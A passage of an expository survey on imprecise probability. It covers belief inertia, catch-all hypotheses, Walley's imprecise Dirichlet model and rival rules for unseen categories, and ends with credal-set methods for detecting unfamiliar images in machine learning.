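Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, reports that statisticians who work with sets avoid the problem by settling for "near-ignorance", meaning wide intervals that stop short of 0 and 1. In his example, the credence in each of three hypotheses runs from 0.05 to 0.9. Five results like the doctor's would raise the lowest credence in the favoured hypothesis to 0.93. Even limits of 0.001 and 0.999 would work, since nine such results would raise the lowest credence above 0.95.

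This remedy works for C only because every member agrees on how strongly the test supports it. Vallinder describes a case without such agreement. A coin has an unknown bias, and a person's set contains every opinion about what the bias is. After she sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, her credence that the next toss will land heads still runs from 0 to 1. James Joyce had suggested, without endorsing the idea, excluding members that start too close to 0 or 1 and members that rule out a whole range of biases. Vallinder proves that this is not enough. If the starting interval runs from 0.05 to 0.95, the members' credences will still cover that whole interval whatever the tosses show.

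One such member starts at 0.94 and is as hard to move as someone who has already seen 10,000 tosses, 9,400 of them heads. After the 1,000 real tosses it has 9,900 heads in 11,000, so its credence is 0.9. Vallinder mentions a restricted family of opinions that he thinks would allow learning, but his condition limits only the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails, and this member can satisfy it. She needs to limit the number of imaginary tosses. If no member behaves as if it had seen more than ten, the real ones bring her credence in heads to between about 0.496 and 0.504. (The imprecise Dirichlet model, a standard statistical tool, fixes this number in advance.)

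Evidence may not be able to justify such a limit. Vallinder argues that the evidential view, on which the set includes every credence function compatible with the evidence, makes inertia almost universal. A person who has no evidence yet can rule out almost no functions. She can match her credence to a known chance, but first she has to learn the chance. To infer it from a coin's symmetry, she must already think that, for example, the time of day doesn't affect how coins land, and her credence in that physical claim also starts out running from 0 to 1. She would end up with that interval for everything her evidence doesn't logically settle.

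She could instead discard members that gave the evidence too low a probability. But Vallinder notes that her final set could then depend on the order in which the evidence arrived, and that she might discard every member. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, finds that inertia can also make a person's opinion about a new hypothesis depend on whether she thought of it before or after getting the evidence. Suppose two doctors have the same test results. One thought of C before the tests and admitted every credence in it, so the results don't change her interval. The other thinks of C afterwards and uses the results to choose a moderate interval.

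These are good reasons to reject the rule that the set must include everything the evidence allows, but not to reject intervals in general. Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* argues that inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise credences. Moss's *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (2020) proposes solving inertia with constraints on the set as a whole. Vallinder suggests letting people choose how cautious to be, within limits, although he thinks this gives up much of the advantage that people with imprecise credences have over those who choose a precise prior.

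### An interval for "something else"

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that scientists should reason with the hypotheses somebody has seriously put forward, and he introduced the catch-all to cover the rest. The standard complaint, which Salmon made, concerns its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. For evidence E and unknown hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on,

P(E | something else) = Σ P(Hᵢ | something else) × P(E | Hᵢ)

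and nobody can fill in either factor for a hypothesis that nobody has conceived. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, argues that the catch-all should have neither a definite prior nor a definite likelihood, and that the arguments for always including it fail.

Putting an interval on the catch-all's prior does not answer the complaint. Suppose the food inspector had given "something else" a prior of exactly 0.1 and allowed it every likelihood from 0 to 1. After her five positive tests, her credence in it would run from 0 to over 0.99. Enough unremarkable results would raise the upper end just as far, although a high upper end may seem right in her case because neither of her hypotheses about the kitchen explains the tests well. Any given sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰, so if someone started with 0.9 on a fair coin and 0.1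 on "something else", their credence in the catch-all would run from 0 to almost 1 after 100 tosses, whatever the sequence.

Joyce accepts inertia in the coin case because, he argues, someone who knows nothing about a coin also doesn't know how to learn about it. This argument is more convincing for a catch-all than for a coin. But if the inspector accepts inertia for the catch-all, she can't tell a surprising sequence from an ordinary one, so she needs some limit on the catch-all's likelihood as well as on its prior.

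A limit on the prior is useful for another reason. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, by Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide, distinguishes a reserve of definite but unknown size from one with no definite size. Only a reserve of definite size restricts how much credence new hypotheses can take.

### The cost of width in a betting game

An interval may narrow too slowly to be useful. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis simulate players betting on coin tosses. In each game, a player saw four new tosses and could then bet on another or abstain. A bet on heads cost δ, which was drawn at random for each game, and a bet on tails cost 1 − δ. Either bet paid 1 if it won. Each test lasted 1,000 games, and the coins landed heads with a probability of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1. One player started with a single flat prior,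 which treats every bias as equally likely, and maximised its expected winnings. The others started with a set of priors, some favouring heads and some tails, and used nine different decision rules.

The precise player made significantly more on average. It consistently won when the coin was strongly biased. With the other coins, some imprecise players matched it but none did better. It was also better at avoiding net losses, which is surprising because people often recommend imprecise credences for their caution.

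Suppose a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has just landed heads four times in a row. The precise player's credence in heads is now 5/6. Another player has a set of credences, one of which started out equivalent to having observed one head and nine tails, and is now 5/14, or about 0.36. If a bet that pays 1 on heads costs 0.6, the precise player takes it. The other player bets only when every credence in the set favors betting, so they abstain and give up 0.3 on average.

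Radzvilas and colleagues call this the ambiguity dilemma, because a narrower set of probabilities performs better but represents ignorance less well. Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2025) find in a follow-up, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions under ambiguity*, that Dempster–Shafer theory faces the same dilemma.

The players knew that each coin's bias was constant, so they could not overlook any hypothesis, and a flat prior learns quickly in such a game. The doctor has one patient and no reason to think 0.175 is a similarly good starting point for C. She can still learn from the simulations that a very wide interval is not automatically the cautious choice, especially when useful data will arrive quickly.

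### Where limits could come from

Records of past surprises are probably the best guide to the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson observe that people learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have missed something. The history of technology, for example, suggests that carbon capture may have consequences nobody has thought of. The doctor could go through 100 old cases and count the patients whose condition was not on her first list. If there were 12, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.07 to 0.2. With only 25 cases and 3 surprises, it would be about 0.04 to 0.3.

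The records can also supply some of the missing likelihood. Suppose that 6 of the 12 surprises came with an unexplained blood count, as did 11 of the other 88 cases. Then 6 of the 17 patients with such a blood count had something unexpected, so seeing one should raise her credence in "something else" from 0.12 to about 0.35. The complaint about the catch-all's likelihood holds for detailed predictions but is too strong for broad features of the evidence. However, the records probably undercount surprises, because a patient whose real disease nobody ever identified is recorded as a correct diagnosis. Someone working with a new technology has no such records.

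Knowing how a disease works helps more with C. If one in eight patients with A or B has a blood count this odd, as in the invented records, C cannot make such a count more than eight times as probable, because no probability exceeds 1. This would give the doctor a good reason to exclude the twentyfold assumption, which she had dismissed on a hunch, and to keep 0.3 as her upper limit. If she also knows that C damages blood cells, she can rule out that C makes an odd count *less* probable, which supports the lower limit of 0.05.

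A preference for simplicity can limit the credence given to hypotheses tailored to the data. After ten coin tosses, anyone can propose that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order. The sequence has a probability of 1 under this proposal and 1/1,024 if the coin is fair. But there are 1,024 proposals of this kind, and if they share their credence equally, the low prior of each exactly cancels that advantage. A preference for simplicity doesn't help much with C, which is no more complicated than A or B, or with the catch-all, which has no content that could be called simple or complicated.

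It also matters how a hypothesis came to mind. People find hypotheses through what they read, whom they talk to and what they want to be true, so the ones they have found are not a random sample. If the doctor thought of C only because she had just read an article about it, her thinking of it is not evidence about this patient. If she is five times as likely to think of C when a patient has it as when a patient doesn't, thinking of it should raise her upper limit from 0.3 to 0.68. But if the odd blood count reminded her of C, raising the limit because she thought of C would count the same evidence twice.

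This bias is harder to correct for in the catch-all. Someone who has thought of ten ways for a plan to succeed and two for it to fail may have been looking mainly for successes, or she may be an anxious person who has already found nearly all the failures. She should not assume that the possibilities she has missed balance out just because she can't tell which way her search was biased. Her ignorance is a reason to widen the interval in both directions, by an amount that depends on how biased the search could have been. The doctor can estimate that from her old cases, but for a question that arises only once, there may be no past cases to check.

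### Hypotheses that keep arriving

In a long inquiry, new hypotheses can do harm even after someone has found the true one. Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether a person who keeps adding hypotheses is still certain to have her probability for the next outcome converge to the true probability. She is if she adds only finitely many, but may not be if she never stops adding them.

In the simplest example, a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent's list of hypotheses already includes the true one. Every so often someone proposes a new hypothesis on which the next toss is certain to land tails, and she gives it the same probability each time, a little over 1/10. This alone puts her probability of tails above the true value of 1/10 by at least the same margin each time, so her probability never settles at the true value.

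A limited reserve does not prevent this. Suppose the coin is fair and each newcomer takes half of what is left in the reserve, so the reserve never runs out. Each newcomer fits the past tosses perfectly, because somebody devised it after seeing them. After 20 tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis has given the observed sequence a probability of about one in a million. If that were her only other hypothesis, her credence in a newcomer with a prior of 1/1,000 would rise to 99.9 per cent and distort her next prediction. The newcomers' priors keep shrinking, but if they arrive far enough apart, each still fits the tosses so much better than its rivals that it gets most of her credence. John Earman worried that later theories would get too little credence from a shrinking reserve, but Sterkenburg and de Heide think the danger is that they get too much.

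Their remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. They stipulate that it made the past data exactly as probable as the person's own predictions did, so the person's initial credence in it equals its prior. Together with a limited reserve, this guarantees that the person's probability for the next outcome converges with probability 1 once the true hypothesis is on the list. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the same holds for predictions about the whole future. The drawback is that the food inspector's five positive tests could not support the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated, because she thought of it afterwards. Her credence in it would stay at 1 per cent instead of rising to 98 per cent, and to test it she would have to try the strips on something sterile.

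Using a credal set does not restore the guarantee. If the set has finitely many members and each follows the remedy, they will all converge. But Sterkenburg and de Heide also prove that, for some infinite lists of hypotheses that include the true one, every possible sequence of outcomes makes some prior fail to converge on the truth, even though that prior gives every hypothesis on the list some weight. A very wide set containing all of these priors would always have a member that failed to converge, although each member on its own converges with probability 1.

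A set of credences can leave open how much the old evidence should count, and the doctor's set already does. At 0.05, C gets no credit for the blood count, as the remedy requires, and at 0.3 it gets as much as an eightfold limit allows. The doctor will not go on thinking of new diagnoses for one patient forever, so she can keep the upper part of her interval without endangering convergence. A clinic that kept adding diseases to its list for decades, each suggested by cases it had already seen, would have more reason to drop the upper part.

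## The imprecise Dirichlet model for unknown categories

The doctor has to set her limits separately for each new diagnosis. Someone who can observe the same kind of event repeatedly can use a general formula instead, even if she cannot list the outcomes in advance. Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, illustrates this with a closed bag of marbles in unknown colours. His imprecise Dirichlet model gives every colour a probability interval from 0 to 1 before the first draw, and the intervals narrow with more draws.

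### Imaginary marbles

Suppose she puts each marble back after looking at it, so that the share of each colour in the bag stays the same. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for these unknown shares. A Dirichlet prior is a probability distribution over them whose density is proportional to

x₁^(s × t₁ − 1) × x₂^(s × t₂ − 1) × …

Here tⱼ is the share she initially expects colour j to have, so the t's add up to 1, and s measures how firmly she expects it. The prior works as if she had already seen s imaginary marbles, a fraction tⱼ of them in colour j. After N real draws, nⱼ of them in colour j, her probability that the next marble has that colour is

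(nⱼ + s × tⱼ) / (N + s)

which averages the observed share and the expected share, with weights N and s.

Walley's credal set contains every Dirichlet prior with the same s, whatever its expected shares. As tⱼ approaches 0 or 1, the formula approaches the ends of an interval:

from nⱼ / (N + s) to (nⱼ + s) / (N + s)

Suppose she draws seven red marbles, two blue and one green, and sets s to 2. Red gets an interval from 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.58 to 0.75. Purple, which she has not seen, gets 0 to 2/12. If s is 1, red gets 7/11 to 8/11, or 0.64 to 0.73, and purple gets 0 to 1/11.

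The set avoids inertia because every member has only s imaginary marbles to set against the real ones.

### Laplace's rule and the list of colours

Laplace's rule uses a single prior, which amounts to adding one imaginary marble of each listed colour to the draws. With K colours listed, the probability of colour j is (nⱼ + 1) / (N + K). If she lists only "red" and "not red", the probability of red after the ten draws is 8/12, or 0.67. If she lists ten colours, it is 8/20, or 0.4, and if she lists a hundred, it is 0.07. The draws are the same each time, and someone who does not know which colours exist has no correct list to use.

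*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard 2006) reviews other single priors that statisticians have proposed for ignorance. Jeffreys' prior adds half a marble per colour, and Perks's divides one marble equally among the colours, so both still depend on the list of colours. Haldane's adds none, so it does not depend on the list, but drawing one red marble would make someone practically certain that the whole bag is red.

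Walley concludes that her inferences should not depend on how she divides the possible outcomes, a principle known as representation invariance. His model satisfies it because merging two colours merges their imaginary marbles and leaves the total at s. Suppose she has drawn three marbles, one yellow and none red. If s is 2, the probability that the next is red or yellow ranges from 1/5 to 3/5, whether she lists red and yellow separately or together and however she divides the other colours.

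A similar principle applies before any draws. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, report Walley's proof that the interval from 0 to 1 is the only prior assignment that is the same for every colour and doesn't depend on the list of colours. A single prior that gives every colour the same probability must give red 1/2 on a list of two and 1/3 on a list of three. This is a strong argument for sets of probabilities if the list really should make no difference.

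Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, deny that. They represent each colour as one segment of a spinning wheel, with the order and sizes of the segments unknown. Ten draws mark ten lines that cut the wheel into ten slices, and the next draw is equally likely to fall in each slice. A slice between two red lines must be red, but a slice between a red line and a blue one could be red, blue or some colour she has not seen. In this model, a more detailed record can give a wider interval. After one yellow, one blue and one white marble, the probability of "red or yellow" ranges from 0 to 1, but if she had recorded the blue and white marbles only as "other", it would range from 0 to 2/3.

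Coolen and Augustin reply that nobody should judge an inference from a coarse record by details that the record omits. That is reasonable for someone who has only the coarse record, but someone who has the detailed one could still discard the details and get the narrower interval. It is hard to see why discarding information should make her inference more precise.

### The choice of s

Walley's model does not need a list of categories, but it does need a value for s. Bernard describes s as the number of draws needed to halve the interval's initial width, since the width after N draws is s / (N + s). If s is 1, one marble takes her halfway from complete ignorance to precision, and her lower probability that the second marble will match the first rises to 1/2. If s is 2, it rises to 1/3. Coolen and Augustin report that several statisticians who discussed Walley's paper found this inference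 too bold. In the wheel model, the lower probability of a colour stays at 0 until she has seen that colour twice.

One argument for s = 1 starts from Perks's prior. If red makes up an unknown fraction of the list, it gets that fraction of the one imaginary marble. Varying the fraction from 0 to 1 gives red exactly Walley's interval for s = 1. Treating Laplace's rule the same way gives an interval from 0 to 1 whatever the data.

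Another argument comes from classical significance tests. Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10, and a statistician tests the hypothesis that its chance of heads is at most 1/2. Her p-value, the probability of data this extreme if that chance is exactly 1/2, lies between 11/1,024 and 56/1,024, depending on when she planned to stop tossing and whether she counts results exactly as extreme as her own. With s = 1, the imprecise model gives the hypothesis a probability between the same two figures.

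These agreements help statisticians reconcile rival methods, but they don't show that one or two imaginary marbles suit a bag that could contain anything. Bernard reports a suggested range of 1 to 2 for s, with some newer arguments for 2 when there are many categories, and calls the problem unsettled. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) uses a related model to compare two groups. It sets s to about 0.41 so that one observation from each group halves the initial width, a criterion it concedes is subjective.

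The choice of s matters most for things that have not happened yet. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that s = 2 pulls the estimates much too close to zero when engineers have recorded no failures of a given kind. It instead sets limits on both s and the expected shares, following a suggestion of Walley's. If the doctor starts with an expected share for C between 0.05 and 0.3 and none of her next ten patients has it, s = 2 gives an interval of 0.008 to 0.05, while s = 10 gives 0.025 to 0.15. With this approach, she again has to defend her limits, as she did without the model.

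### Colours nobody has drawn

A lower probability of 0 for purple seems acceptable, since the bag may contain no purple marbles. She has not ruled purple out, because its upper probability is 1/6. Under the maxmin rule she would give up nothing for a bet on purple, but she would give up as much as 1/6 of a unit of utility to insure against losing one unit if the next marble is purple.

The model is less satisfactory when the unseen colour stands for a rare disaster. In one of Bernard's examples, someone draws 100 marbles and none is red. With s = 1, the probability that the next marble is red is at most 1/101. But the probability that more than one marble in a thousand is red ranges from 0 to about 0.9, so she can say very little about whether a risk of that size exists.

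The upper limit causes more trouble. Suppose her ten marbles had ten different colours, so that every draw surprised her. With s = 2, the model still gives another new colour a probability of at most 1/6, the same limit as if all ten had been red. This follows from representation invariance, because she can describe either set of draws as "ten marbles in colours I have now seen, none in any other", which omits how many colours there were.

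The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, does use the variety of the draws. It sets the probability of a new colour equal to the share of draws whose colour has appeared exactly once. This share is also the probability that a marble removed at random from her record would have a colour missing from the rest. With seven red marbles, two blue and one green, the estimate is 1/10.

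Ecologists face the same problem when they sample species, and statisticians have devised priors for it. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how such priors can represent the beliefs of someone who is unaware of what she may find. She cannot think about purple if she has never conceived of it, but she can think "the third marble will match the first" or "the fourth will be new". If the order of draws doesn't matter to her, she should find "new, repeat, new" as likely as "new, new, repeat" when both end with one colour seen twice and another once. With further assumptions, her probability for a new colour after N draws in k colours is

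(α × k + θ) / (N + θ)

and her probability for a colour seen nⱼ times is (nⱼ − α) / (N + θ), where α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α.

This is like drawing from an urn with a black ball of weight θ. When she draws a coloured ball, she returns it with another of the same colour. When she draws the black ball, she returns it and adds a black ball of weight α and a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α. Each new colour therefore makes later new colours more likely, unless α is 0. De Morgan's rule from 1838 sets α to 0 and θ to 1.

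The table gives the probability that an eleventh marble will have a new colour.

| First ten marbles | Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | Wheel model | Good–Turing | De Morgan | Two-parameter rule, α = 0.5, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All red | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Seven red, two blue, one green | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Ten different colours | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

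The imprecise Dirichlet model can be badly wrong here even though it looks cautious. If 12 of the doctor's last 100 patients had diseases she saw only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next patient's disease will be new to her records is 0.12. Walley's model with s = 2 gives a chance of at most 0.02.

Its rivals also have problems. Good–Turing is too extreme in small samples, as the certainties in the table show. All the methods that count colours depend on how finely she sorts them. If one person calls ten marbles "blue" and another sees ten different shades, Good–Turing would give them opposite predictions. This may not trouble biologists much, because they have fairly settled views about which animals belong to the same species, but doctors disagree more often about where one disease ends and another begins.

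The two-parameter rule also needs values for α and θ. Schipper shows how to derive them from a person's choices among bets, but this method measures her beliefs about novelty without showing what they should be. If she has no good reason to pick one value of α, she could keep a set of them. With θ at 1 and α anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, the probability of a new colour is 0.11 to 0.16 after ten red marbles and 0.32 to 0.77 after ten marbles of different colours. The probability is still imprecise, but its lower bound is positive. This seems a better model of her position than an interval that ignores how often new colours have appeared.

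### Draws she may have misread

Walley's model assumes that she never misidentifies a colour. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) prove in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* that if every colour has some chance, however small, of being mistaken for every other, all the intervals stay at 0 to 1 no matter how many marbles she draws.

Suppose an agent draws two marbles from a bag of red and blue ones, with s set to 2, and both look red. If she cannot be mistaken, the probability of red ranges from 0.5 to 1. If she misreads one marble in a hundred, the result is different for a member of the set that initially gave red a probability of one in a million. On that member, she is far more likely to have misread two blue marbles than to have drawn two red ones. Its probability for red therefore rises to only about 0.002, instead of the 0.5 it would reach with perfect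 observation. More draws would raise this member's probability, but not those of more extreme members, so inertia returns.

The errors barely affect moderate priors in the set. The one with equal expected shares gives a probability of about 0.75 with or without them. In another of the paper's examples, with an error rate of 20 per cent, the upper probability of one colour appears to be 0.34 on an ordinary graph, because the rise to 1 is visible only for priors with an expected share above 0.99999.

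The 2009 paper extends the result to other sets of priors whose initial probabilities range from 0 to 1, and applies it to medical tests. If a test for C sometimes gives false positives and false negatives, the doctor's interval for the proportion of people with C never narrows, however many people she tests. Applying Walley's model to the test results and correcting for the errors afterwards can produce impossible probabilities. After ten negative results from a test that errs 20 per cent of the time, C would have an upper probability of about −0.06. This happens because the model gives positive results too low a probability, when such a test should produce about two in ten even if nobody has C.

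Excluding the extreme members restores learning. If every member must expect at least 1 per cent of each colour, the two apparently red marbles give red an interval from 0.48 to 0.995, nearly as good as with perfect observation. But the limits then depend on the list of colours again, because she cannot apply this minimum to more than a hundred colours, and merging red and yellow gives them a joint minimum of 2 per cent. Piatti and colleagues recognise that such a restriction needs a justification, and suggest that realistic models may have to give up either equal treatment of the outcomes or independence from the list. They also say they cannot yet explain why people who ignore the errors and use Walley's model have often got useful results.

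### From marbles to new theories

The model helps the doctor where she can count confirmed cases. If 5 of 100 patients had C, then with s = 2 the base rate of C lies between 5/102 and 7/102, or 0.049 and 0.069. This interval replaces her vague "about one in twenty" and narrows as the clinic sees more patients. But the model doesn't help with the odd blood count, so her credence that this patient has C still runs from 0.049 to 0.37.

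The model also requires the draws to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probability of the sequence. Bruno de Finetti's theorem connects this assumption to draws from a bag with fixed but unknown proportions, and *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) extends the theorem to imprecise probabilities. Patients at one clinic may be roughly exchangeable if the clinic's population and the diseases in circulation stay much the same.

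She must also be able to recognise a new category when she meets it. A purple marble looks new even to someone who has no word for purple, but a patient with C may not look new to a doctor who has never thought of C. Her old records list only A and B, although up to 30 of the 100 patients may have had C. With no recorded cases of C, Walley's model with s = 2 would give it an upper probability of 0.02, when its true share could be 0.3. Good–Turing would give any new disease a probability of 0, because no diagnosis in those records appears only once.

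She has even less to count when the new possibility is a scientific theory. Physicists observe planets and clocks, not whether a theory is true, and a new theory gains or loses support according to how probable it makes those observations. They could instead count how many past theories gave way to an idea that nobody had conceived when those theories were accepted. But later theories have usually passed tests that earlier ones never faced, so the order of the cases matters, and nobody knows yet whether the theories physicists accept today will give way in the same manner.

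## Sets of probabilities in machine learning

Someone who draws a purple marble can see that its colour is new, but a program that classifies images may not detect when an image shows something new. Its designers choose a fixed list of labels and train it on many labelled examples. For each image it is then given, it outputs a probability for every label on the list, and these add up to 1. A program trained only to tell cars from trucks may assign a probability close to 1 to "truck" when given a photograph of a dog. Researchers have therefore built classifiers that output a credal set instead of a single distribution, hoping that the set will be wide when an image is unlike the training examples.

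### Two kinds of uncertainty

In machine learning, aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the events themselves, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance, which more data or a better model could reduce. A person who knows that a coin is fair has only aleatoric uncertainty about the next toss, but someone who doesn't know its bias has both kinds. An image classifier's uncertainty is aleatoric when a photograph is so blurred that half of all viewers would call it a cat and half a dog, because more examples would not settle the label. Its uncertainty is epistemic when the photograph is sharp but shows a breed missing from the training data.

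A classifier that outputs one distribution might give cat and dog 0.5 each in both cases. One that outputs a credal set could give cat an interval from 0.48 to 0.52 for the blurred photograph and from 0.1 to 0.9 for the unfamiliar breed. Bayesian methods can make the same distinction with a probability distribution over possible classifiers. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) argues that sets represent ignorance better, because a distribution always involves assumptions beyond which classifiers are plausible.

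### Ways to build the set

Most methods train several neural networks on the same data and use the differences between their predictions. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) starts with an ordinary ensemble, a handful of networks that differ only in their random starting points. For each label, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives.

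| | Rain | Sun | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Third forecast | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Interval | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Single prediction | 0.325 | 0.2875 | 0.3875 |

To get a single prediction, they go the same fraction of the way up each interval, choosing the fraction that makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Here the lower ends total 0.4 and the widths total 1.6, so the fraction is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, and the most probable weather is cloud. As with the urn, the separate intervals allow probabilities that no weighted average of the three forecasts gives, such as 0.1 for rain, 0.6 for sun and 0.3 for cloud.

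*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) objects that when a set of probabilities comes from an ensemble of networks, its width reflects only the networks' random starting points. The width may also be too small in large models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports Kirsch's finding that, in these models, an ensemble's supposedly independent members can behave like a much smaller ensemble.

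Löhr and colleagues instead decide in advance how badly a network may fit the data. A network's likelihood L is the probability it gives to the training labels, and its relative likelihood is

γ(h) = L(h) / L(best network)

The credal set contains the predictions of every network whose relative likelihood, γ, is at least some threshold α. In the paper's example, a fair coin lands heads in six of ten tosses. The best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6, and the true chance, 0.5, has a relative likelihood of 0.82. The interval therefore excludes 0.5 when α is 0.9, running from about 0.53 to 0.67, but includes it when α is 0.8, running from about 0.49 to 0.7.

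Nobody can check every possible network, so the method trains one as well as possible and stops training the others early, at relative likelihoods spread between α and 1. It also initializes the networks so that different networks assign probabilities near 1 to different labels. The set therefore covers nearly every distribution at first and shrinks as the networks learn. An ordinary ensemble's set is narrowest before training, because the untrained networks all give every label roughly the same probability.

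The method in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) is closer to the sets of priors that philosophers discuss. A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This method uses several priors and several likelihood functions, and the paper recommends two to five of each. According to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), the method trains a network for each combination of prior and likelihood, so 4 to 25 networks, and takes all weighted averages of their predictions.

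In credal deep ensembles, each network outputs a lower and an upper probability for every label. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that these ensembles recognise unfamiliar images better than ordinary ensembles do. However, Löhr and colleagues found that the networks' intervals shrink almost to single numbers, because the training objective pushes the lower and upper probabilities together.

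### Recognising unfamiliar images

To test whether a classifier is more uncertain about unfamiliar kinds of images, researchers mix images of the kinds it was trained on with images of other kinds. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The "near" test used objects that have no label in ImageNet but resemble ones that do, and the "far" test used textures and wildlife. The table also includes the method from *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), which avoids training an ensemble.

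| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Decalibration | 0.644 | 0.678 |

On the far test, an ordinary ensemble provides most of the improvement over a single network, and the best credal method adds less than 0.01. Credal sets help more on the near test, where the best method improves on the ordinary ensemble by about 0.02, but even the best methods rank about one pair in five wrongly. Training took roughly 3 hours for a single network and 25 for an ensemble. The credal methods were no better than an ordinary ensemble at identifying familiar images the classifier was likely to misclassify.

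A credal set should also contain the true distribution of labels. Löhr and colleagues measure coverage, the share of inputs for which it does. They estimate the true distribution from many people's answers, such as about 50 per photograph for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with ten labels. Lowering α widens the sets and raises coverage, but it makes unfamiliar images harder to detect because familiar images get wide sets too. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, AUROC was 0.948 with α at 1, 0.906 at 0.8 and 0.582 at 0.2. The choice of α therefore depends on whether the sets are meant to contain the true distribution or to help detect unfamiliar images.

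All these sets depend on how the networks were trained more than on how much evidence there is about the image in question. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, try to measure that evidence directly. Their method uses one trained network, which represents each image internally as a list of numbers called its features. They compare a new image's features with those of every training example and give each example a weight between 0 and 1 according to how similar it is. The total weight e acts like a number of observations, as draws do in the imprecise Dirichlet model. If p̂ is the weighted share of each label among these examples, the set contains every distribution p for which

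KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p is from p̂. Suppose there are two labels, α is 0.95 and 90 per cent of the weight belongs to cats. If e is 10, the interval for cat runs from about 0.87 to 0.93. If e is 0.1, because hardly any training example resembles the image, it runs from about 0.42 to almost 1.

They tested this on photographs of blood cells, which they corrupted more and more severely. As the classifier's accuracy fell sharply, the sets from six other credal methods barely widened, while their own widened substantially. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, their method also scored 0.931 on CIFAR-100, a similar but separate collection, against 0.918 for the best of the others. It needs only one pass through one network. One of the six, the method of *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*,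 aims to improve on random starting points, but it scored almost exactly the same as the credal wrapper.

### How to measure the size of a set

AUROC needs a single uncertainty score for each image, and researchers disagree about how to get one from a credal set. Many use entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

One measure of epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. In the weather example, the highest is 1.58, for equal probabilities, and the lowest is 1.16, for the third forecast, so epistemic uncertainty is about 0.43.

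This measure behaves oddly even with two labels. The interval from 0 to 0.5 scores 1, the same as the interval from 0 to 1, which represents complete ignorance. The intervals from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0 to 0.4 are equally wide, but the first scores 0.12 and the second scores 0.97. In their 2026 paper, Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found that the measure violates desirable properties, and they repeat their tests with other measures.

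One alternative is the set's volume. With two labels, this is the length of the interval, but Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, show that volume is less meaningful when there are more labels. For example, the credal set for the urn is a line segment within the triangle of possible distributions, because red's probability is fixed. Its area is therefore zero, although blue's probability varies widely. The generalised Hartley measure is another option, but it involves every subset of the labels, and 100 labels have more than 10³⁰ subsets. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) proposes measures based on distance. A simple approach is to average the widths of the intervals. Löhr and colleagues do this in their 2025 paper, but they call the result an indicator of the set's size and deny that it measures epistemic uncertainty.

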